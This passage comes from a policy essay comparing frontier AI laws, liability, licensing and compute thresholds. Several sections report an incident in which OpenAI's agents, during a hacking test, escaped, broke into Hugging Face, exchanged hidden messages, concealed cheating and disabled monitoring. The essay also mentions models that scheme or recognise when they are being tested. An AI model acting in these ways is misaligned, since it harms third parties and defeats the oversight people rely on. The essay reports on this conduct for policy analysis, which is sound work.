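| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force for new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not law |
| Computation used in training | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>25</sup>, or by decision of the European Commission | More than 10<sup>26</sup> |
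| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Every provider of such a model | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Risk covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As in California | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Much as in California |
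| Outside examination | Not required | Not required | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | A yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or recall it in the EU market | The Commerce Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension |

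Under the two state laws, a catastrophic risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The harm can range from an accident that seriously injures 51 people to human extinction, so a company could meet its duties with a plan that deals mainly with the smaller disasters. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves out much military use.

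The fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would risk a fine of $1 million for a violation in California and up to $1.5 billion in the EU. Smaller developers must still report incidents in California and New York, but only developers with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined for failing to report. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could therefore be exempt from the fines. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would also apply only to companies with substantial revenue, so a company that tried to build superintelligence without selling products first could avoid them.

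The EU has no revenue test, but its duties apply only when a company places a model on the EU market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research may fall outside them. The state laws are better here because they require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Covering internal use matters a great deal if the main danger is recursive self-improvement, which can happen long before a release.

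The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the final version largely follows California's law. She had a point, because developers and courts would have struggled to agree on what was unreasonable. But the change replaced a rule that might have kept a dangerous model off the market with rules that are easier to check.

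California also dropped a proposed audit requirement. A version of SB 53 described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has since passed a law that does require audits. Its disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, and large developers must publish a plan and undergo audits starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and that companies must publish a redacted report.

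However, an Illinois auditor will check whether a company meets its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company could pass by following a weak plan, and a company with a more ambitious plan could fail for missing a safeguard that the first company never promised.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in have counted?

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much reporting duties depend on the definition of an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The two laws define these incidents in almost the same words.

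Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and in any case the agents were attacking somebody else's computers.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents exchanged hidden messages and concealed their cheating. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test with the safeguards off was such an evaluation. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report one of the most alarming AI incidents so far, although it did disclose the attack.

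The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) omits the injury requirement, so any loss of control over a frontier model would count. Regulators would probably receive more reports of minor problems, but they could also learn about a dangerous failure before it hurt anyone.

### Every company draws its own line

A plan has to specify when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the limits that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published.

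OpenAI had two levels for hacking. A model reached "High" if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reached "Critical" if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Google DeepMind had one level, based on how much additional harm the model was expected to cause. Anthropic had none. An earlier version of its policy had put off setting a limit for hacking, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

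An auditor checking each company against its own plan could have approved both OpenAI and Anthropic when they announced new models in April 2026, even though their plans treated the models differently. Testers gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI rated its model High, which led to extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Mythos Preview was better at the task, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for this ability and so required nothing. Anthropic limited access to the model by choice.

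Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, under which a model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The rule would apply when the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. With the method they use, a single success is enough to meet that condition, so the number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it would fail all ten attempts and the rule would not apply. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 8%.

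They also estimate the harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. On their main assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To bring that added cost below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

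Those numbers are illustrative, since Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs and assumed that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences cancelled all the extra damage from common attacks such as phishing, about $18 billion of the estimate would remain. The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, because SB 53 uses that figure for a single incident, while the estimate is the total for a year of attacks. The method is useful mainly because it exposes the assumptions behind a company's decision, so an auditor can ask for evidence about each one.

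Limits for biological weapons are harder to audit. All three companies describe the lower level of danger similarly, as substantial help for people with limited expertise or resources. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed this threshold. It also wrote that "many models already" gave significant help if its higher threshold was read literally, which was not what it had meant. An auditor can't do much with a limit that the company doesn't take literally. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit of their own.

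### Have companies kept to their plans?

Published plans vary a great deal in quality. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, compared twelve in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve plans against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, and a good plan doesn't prove good behaviour, but the low scores suggest that an audit that only checked whether companies followed their plans would miss a lot.

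In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as High, and the group argued that OpenAI's safety plan therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the plan's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 lets California enforce what had been a voluntary promise, but it also gives companies a reason to write their promises vaguely.

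California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A disclosure law is supposed to reveal carelessness before an attack, while a lawsuit can punish it afterward.

METR's work at Anthropic is more encouraging. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

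Five days after that assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. METR may not have caused the announcement, but disclosure worked as intended, because an outsider obtained evidence, found that a developer's report was too mild, and told the public.

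The public still couldn't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and the state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but redaction is also convenient for a company whose report an evaluator has just criticised. The understatement doesn't prove that Anthropic broke SB 53, since the law's ban on materially misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

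### Assessors inside the companies

METR could make this finding because it had unusually good access. Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. With four assessors, a problem is less likely to go unreported because one friendly organisation missed or excused it, but all four might miss a danger that none of them was assigned to look for. Delays to publication are a particular problem when a new model may be helping to build its successor within weeks.

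Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody responds, and it depends on the company's consent for its access.

The White House accord of September 2026 extended the promise of outside audits to all six signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight:

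- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

This is a sensible structure, and it covers training as well as release. But the accord leaves the choice of auditors open and, as NDTV Profit notes, has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it. Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each grading its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

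Voluntary controls can have real effects. The day before the accord, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing found the model didn't meet safety standards. The testers who found the problem worked for the people who could stop the release. Outsiders need another way to get a decision when the company disagrees with them.

### A verifier with a regulator behind it

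The FRONTIER Act aims to set a common standard and give somebody the power to enforce it. Large developers would publish a plan that met federal minimum requirements and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organisation to judge whether the plan itself was good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

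The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, a power the state laws lack. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

But these orders could come too late, because the risk must be "imminent". The bill defines that as "present or impending", so a model that might help build a dangerous successor in six months may not qualify. Trahan's office describes the orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

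The standard for verifiers is also odd, because they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and would otherwise save 200 lives through better medicine. The expected loss is 100 lives, so the model might pass. If it also had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would rise by 8,000 lives and it would clearly fail. The decision would therefore depend on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure.

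In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill's flexibility, arguing that licensed organisations could judge whether a plan is adequate without Congress fixing technical standards in law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, expects verifiers to improve their methods because they compete with one another and the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails. This would avoid the outcome Yudkowsky fears, in which a legislature imposes one mistaken theory on everybody.

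Competition could also lower standards, because the developer hires the verifier and may prefer a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the risky mortgage securities the banks were selling. The bill addresses this with independence rules and a yearly review of the verification market. It also allows the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its methods become obsolete, so officials wouldn't always have to wait for a disaster before acting. They would still need enough expertise to recognise bad methods.

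The FRONTIER Act would strengthen federal law but prevent states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors had the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also override state laws on how developers build models. That override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. One national rule would be simpler to obey, but if Congress weakened the federal duties and kept the ban on state ones, the public could have less protection than it has now.

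### Paperwork or groundwork?

Critics of disclosure can argue that a company could publish every document, pass every audit and still release a dangerous model. Its safety staff would have spent time on reports instead of research, and a certificate might reassure officials when it meant only that the company had followed its own plan. The objection is strongest against laws that let the company choose the standard and give nobody the power to overrule its choice, as California's law does and New York's soon will.

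There is little sign so far that these laws have made people complacent. Congress became more interested in regulation during 2026, while the states were passing their laws. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that state laws had increased the pressure on federal lawmakers to act. She also warned that oversight was getting harder as models became more powerful, so an audit method that works today may not work for long.

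Supporters reply that every stronger rule depends on the information that disclosure provides. A government that wants to limit dangerous capabilities has to know what current models can do, how often safeguards fail and how fast research is moving. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists some of the missing information, including how often people get around identity checks, hijack accounts or trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anterola and colleagues think compulsory incident reports could become an invaluable source of better estimates.

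The case for disclosure laws depends on who gets to see the information. SB 53 keeps incident reports and assessments of internal use out of California's public records. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Officials may pass the reports to legislators and the federal government, but independent researchers have no right to see them. Staff who know about a danger can go to the attorney general, although the law's new protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk, so an engineer there who noticed that a safety report was wrong would have to rely on other laws.

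## Would licensing or liability do more?

An outsider who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can't do much unless somebody can stop the developer or the developer has its own reason to stop. Under licensing, a regulator can stop the developer by refusing it permission to train or release the model. Liability gives the developer a reason to stop, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to avoid it.

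In the United States, injured people can already sue a company under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. They usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and argues that developing frontier AI should count as one.

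### When each works better

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell compared liability after harm with safety rules set beforehand. He found that the choice between them depends on four things: whether officials or the people creating a risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

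Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Frontier developers know their own models best, and Scherer expected agencies to have trouble hiring AI specialists because companies would pay them more. But nobody can measure the chance that an AGI would escape control. A chief executive who believes the chance is zero will ignore the threat of damages, whereas a licensing official who disagrees can still refuse permission.

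An AGI catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, which favours licensing over liability. The chance that a company would escape being sued also favours licensing. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and victims of a hacking campaign may never learn which model the attackers used. Even if they do, several companies may share the blame. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* describes a hypothetical start-up that sells an AI sales agent to a struggling company, whose managers tell the agent to be more aggressive. The agent then defames competitors, and it is unclear whether the managers or the start-up should pay.

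Liability is usually cheaper to run than licensing, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to examine everyone. This difference matters less when regulating the handful of companies that train frontier models than when regulating the many businesses that use AI.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. An AI agent deleting a customer's files is an ordinary accident, because the loss is modest and the customer knows whom to sue. Losing control of an AGI would be much more like an environmental disaster. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that using both is generally better than relying on one. Regulators don't know enough about each firm to set its precautions correctly, and liability doesn't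 sufficiently deter firms that can't pay or may never be sued.

### A company that cannot pay

Lawyers call people or firms "judgment proof" if they can't fully pay what a court orders them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects their behaviour. The effect could badly distort a decision about AGI.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion wants to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, and a precaution costing $100 million would halve that chance. The expected harm to society would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the precaution is worth 25 times what it costs. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss only from $50 million to $25 million. The company won't take the precaution because it costs more than that reduction.

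A negligence rule works slightly better here than strict liability. If the courts accept the precaution as reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing, so it saves the whole $50 million. That is still less than this precaution costs, but it would justify a $40 million precaution that the company would refuse under strict liability.

The company would have to be worth $200 billion before the $100 million precaution paid for itself. Some developers are worth far more. According to the Common Dreams commentary *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A company worth that much would take the $100 million precaution but refuse one costing $1.5 billion, even though it would still be well worth the price to society.

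Victims could not collect anything like $2 trillion, however. Much of a developer's value rests on investors' expectations of future profits, which a catastrophe would destroy. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever was left.

One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) explains that people who can't pay for the harm they might do will take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often. A minimum of $200 billion would solve the problem in the example, but it would exclude almost every start-up, including any whose work would do more good than harm.

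### Insurance and damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most developed proposal for using liability against catastrophic AI risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two gaps in American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his framework as a combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. The Future of Life Institute also asked for strict liability for general-purpose AI in Fernandez's *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a response to a proposed EU directive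 that the European Commission withdrew in 2025.

Insurance would change the company's decision if the insurer could check its precautions. Suppose the law requires $500 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. The precaution would save the company $250 million on the premium and reduce its own expected loss by $25 million, so the company would take it. But if the insurer can't tell whether the company has been careful, the premium is the same either way, and the company gains only the $25 million. Insurers also have no record of AGI accidents to base a price on, and few would risk $500 billion on one customer.

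In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages to address the part of the risk that nobody can insure. They would "pull forward" the expected cost of a catastrophe by making companies pay for it when an AI has caused a smaller harm and the victims can still sue.

Suppose the flaw that might cause the $5 trillion catastrophe also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident. The company's $50 billion would cover only 1% of the catastrophe. Since the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening, the remaining $4.95 trillion amounts to $4.95 billion of expected harm that the company would never pay for. To make up for this, a court would have to add $49.5 billion to the damages for the small accident ($4.95 billion divided by 10%). If a precaution halves the chance of both events, the company would then save about $2.5 billion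 on average by taking it, the same as society.

| Rule | What the company saves by taking the $100 million precaution | Does it take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $25 million | No |
| Negligence, if courts accept the precaution as reasonable care | $50 million | No |
| Strict liability with $500 billion of insurance, priced by risk | $275 million | Yes |
| Strict liability with punitive damages for small accidents | About $2.5 billion | Yes |
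| A licence that requires the precaution | It may release the model | Yes, if the release is worth more than $100 million to it |

The punitive damages work in this example because the small accident is a hundred times as likely as the catastrophe. If the small accident had only a 1% chance, the damages would have to be $495 billion, and the company couldn't pay those either. The court would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe. A jury that put it at 0.01% instead of 0.1% would cut the damages tenfold.

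A company might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the example, a filter that prevented 90% of small accidents would save the company about $4.5 billion, nearly twice as much as the real precaution, and would remove most of the warnings those accidents provide. Weil concedes that his scheme could have this effect, so he would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That limit is sensible, but a court would have to understand the technology very well to apply it.

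Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, recounts other objections to liability from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. Frazier thinks that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, and that it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. The lack of norms is a problem for negligence, where a court has to decide what reasonable care was, but not for strict liability, which doesn't require that decision.

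Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments have proper regulation. In his reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. He is right about harms that developers can pay for. But liability alone is a weak safeguard against catastrophe, because his scheme depends on frequent small accidents and on judges who can tell what those accidents imply about the risk of one.

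### What a licence would involve

A licence can require the $100 million precaution no matter how little the company could pay in damages. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a licensing system, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate. Posner had proposed an earlier version of licensing, in which a review board could forbid a project before it began.

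A licensing law first has to define which models need a licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That requirement would stop officials from extending their own powers, but a developer that achieved the same abilities with less computation would not be covered until Congress approved a new definition.

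Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would test the model and could demand its code, training data and weights. It would check for signs of loss of control and "scheming behavior", among other dangers. Developers would have to take part in the testing before release, a weaker requirement than having to pass. InfoCom reports that Amodei's November plan would give the testing to government agencies or licensed third parties.

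Once the results are in, whether a model is released may depend on who has the burden of proof. Under a true licence, the developer has to satisfy the regulator before release, so any doubt counts against it. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 puts the burden on the government, so a model whose danger nobody can measure would go ahead. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model would cause harm above the bill's threshold.

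Other proposals lie between the two. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and whether to give federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework is closer to a licence, because independent auditors would verify before release that a developer had met federal standards (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Even the Trump administration considered compulsory clearance in May, which Kevin Hassett, one of its economic advisers, compared to the approval of new drugs (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). The administration settled on a voluntary review.

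Finally, the regulator must be able to withdraw a licence if a model proves more dangerous than it appeared in testing, though this achieves little once the developer has published the weights.

### What a licence can miss

No existing test can show that a highly capable model is safe, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks requiring a check before a model helps to develop its successor is practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model was safe enough. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, is right that a legislature can't leave these questions for later.

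An imperfect test can still be worth having. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches six of them but wrongly rejects nine safe ones. The regulator approves 85 models, four of which are dangerous. The test has reduced the proportion of dangerous models from 10% to just under 5%, while keeping nine useful products off the market. But four dangerous models might still be enough for a disaster, and an official certificate could lead their users to take fewer precautions.

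Sacks's complaint that regulation favours large developers applies to licences too, and a large developer also has more influence over what the regulator counts as good practice. Anthropic's policy framework would exempt most newcomers. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A newcomer could then grow quite large before it needed permission, but it could also become dangerous by then.

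The most important gap is danger before release. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, and explained why a deployment licence might not be enough. Thieves could steal a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and test them on small groups of people, and some may never release a model because they prefer to sell what it produces.

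The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument for licensing development, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A deployment licence would not have covered that stage, and it would require companies to run more tests of this kind. A development licence could set rules for the tests, such as how to isolate the agents and who must watch them. But the regulator would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, as the review boards proposed in the early 2010s would have had to.

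### Scherer's certificate

Scherer suggested using liability to encourage companies to certify their AI systems voluntarily. A new agency would publish safety standards covering a system's risk of causing physical harm, its goals and human control over it. An applicant would submit its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. If a certified system hurt somebody, the victim would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, its makers, sellers and operators would be strictly liable, and the victim could recover full damages from any one of them.

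The agency could not ban anything, because Scherer wanted to avoid stifling innovation and doubted that officials could always tell in advance which kinds of AI were harmful. A company that disagreed with the agency could still sell its product, but would have to pay if it turned out to be wrong. If everyone responsible for a certified system was insolvent, a successful plaintiff could claim from a public fund.

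Strict liability for uncertified systems works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm. If an uncertified system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, strict liability costs the company $100 million on average, which is a good reason to seek the certificate. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so it would spend at most $50 million to avoid liability for a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. A system that could kill millions of people might therefore stay on sale without a certificate.

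The scheme also does little about models that a company never sells or uses commercially, since strict liability applies to uncertified systems in commercial sale or use. Research tests would be exempt if they followed the agency's rules, which might forbid networked computers or limit computing power. Such limits would make testing safer, but a frontier model can't run without powerful computers.

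A stronger combination would require a licence for the few most dangerous models and hold their makers liable even with a licence. Amodei also wants both safety rules and liability, but he would keep the present standard, under which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

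### SB 1047

California nearly adopted a law in 2024 that combined advance duties with later penalties. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm. Outside audits would have begun in 2026.

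Under the bill, developers would have judged their own models without needing an official's approval in advance, and the attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Anthropic wanted the state to rely more on penalties after a disaster and less on supervision before one. In August 2024 the legislature moved some way towards this by dropping a planned regulatory agency and limiting financial penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

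Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. OpenAI preferred federal rules. Other opponents feared that developers would stop publishing model weights if they might be held liable for what others did with them. People worried about catastrophe mostly argued about how much the state should be able to do before anyone was hurt.

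The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He had a point about smaller models, but a rule for the largest ones doesn't prevent a state from regulating smaller ones. The weaker SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computation threshold.

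### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its tests and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a challenge every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on either claim.

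The fines would be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Even if the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as a separate violation by both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the two entities would together owe only $3.5 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it may be hard to show that an internal test made a profit.

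California's demand that OpenAI change its practices, described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), could matter much more. A judge could order better safeguards before anyone suffers a catastrophic loss, so OpenAI's inability to pay for one would not matter. In effect, the judge would be regulating OpenAI's tests. Scherer warned that courts are poorly suited to this kind of work because they focus on the facts of one case and hear from experts chosen by the two sides. An order would also bind only OpenAI, not its competitors.

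At least eight states have brought more conventional suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT has hurt children and given people dangerous advice. Liability works better in those cases because the victims are identifiable and OpenAI can probably afford to cover their losses.

The California case also shows how liability can penalise a company for being candid. By the state's account, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta now cites these incidents against the company. He also cites OpenAI's report that its agents had disabled monitoring, and its years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. A company that had looked less carefully for such failures would have given him less evidence. A duty to report such failures would make staying silent riskier, but SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report even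 the attack on Hugging Face.

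## Could a limit on computing power, or a halt, be enforced?

Computation is relatively easy to regulate because a developer has to find and pay for the chips before training starts. A licensing official, by contrast, may have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and a court usually has to wait until somebody gets hurt. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a training run or a model falls under a rule. Several laws already use one to decide which developers have extra duties. MIRI and other advocates of a halt want to make the threshold a limit that nobody may exceed.

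### Why computing power

Ideas and data are easy to copy and hide, but the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an exclusive international AGI project, adds that every AI needs computing power whatever its design. Officials can therefore limit computing power without choosing a theory of how AGI will work. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

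A crude threshold on computing power does little harm if it only triggers duties such as reporting. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer writes an unnecessary report, and the regulator can still examine the model before doing anything more. A ceiling applies without that examination, so it forbids useful products if it is set too low and lets a dangerous model through if it is set too high.

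*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that the proposals generally set lower computing thresholds than existing laws do. MIRI's proposed ceiling is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's.

### The agreement MIRI drafted

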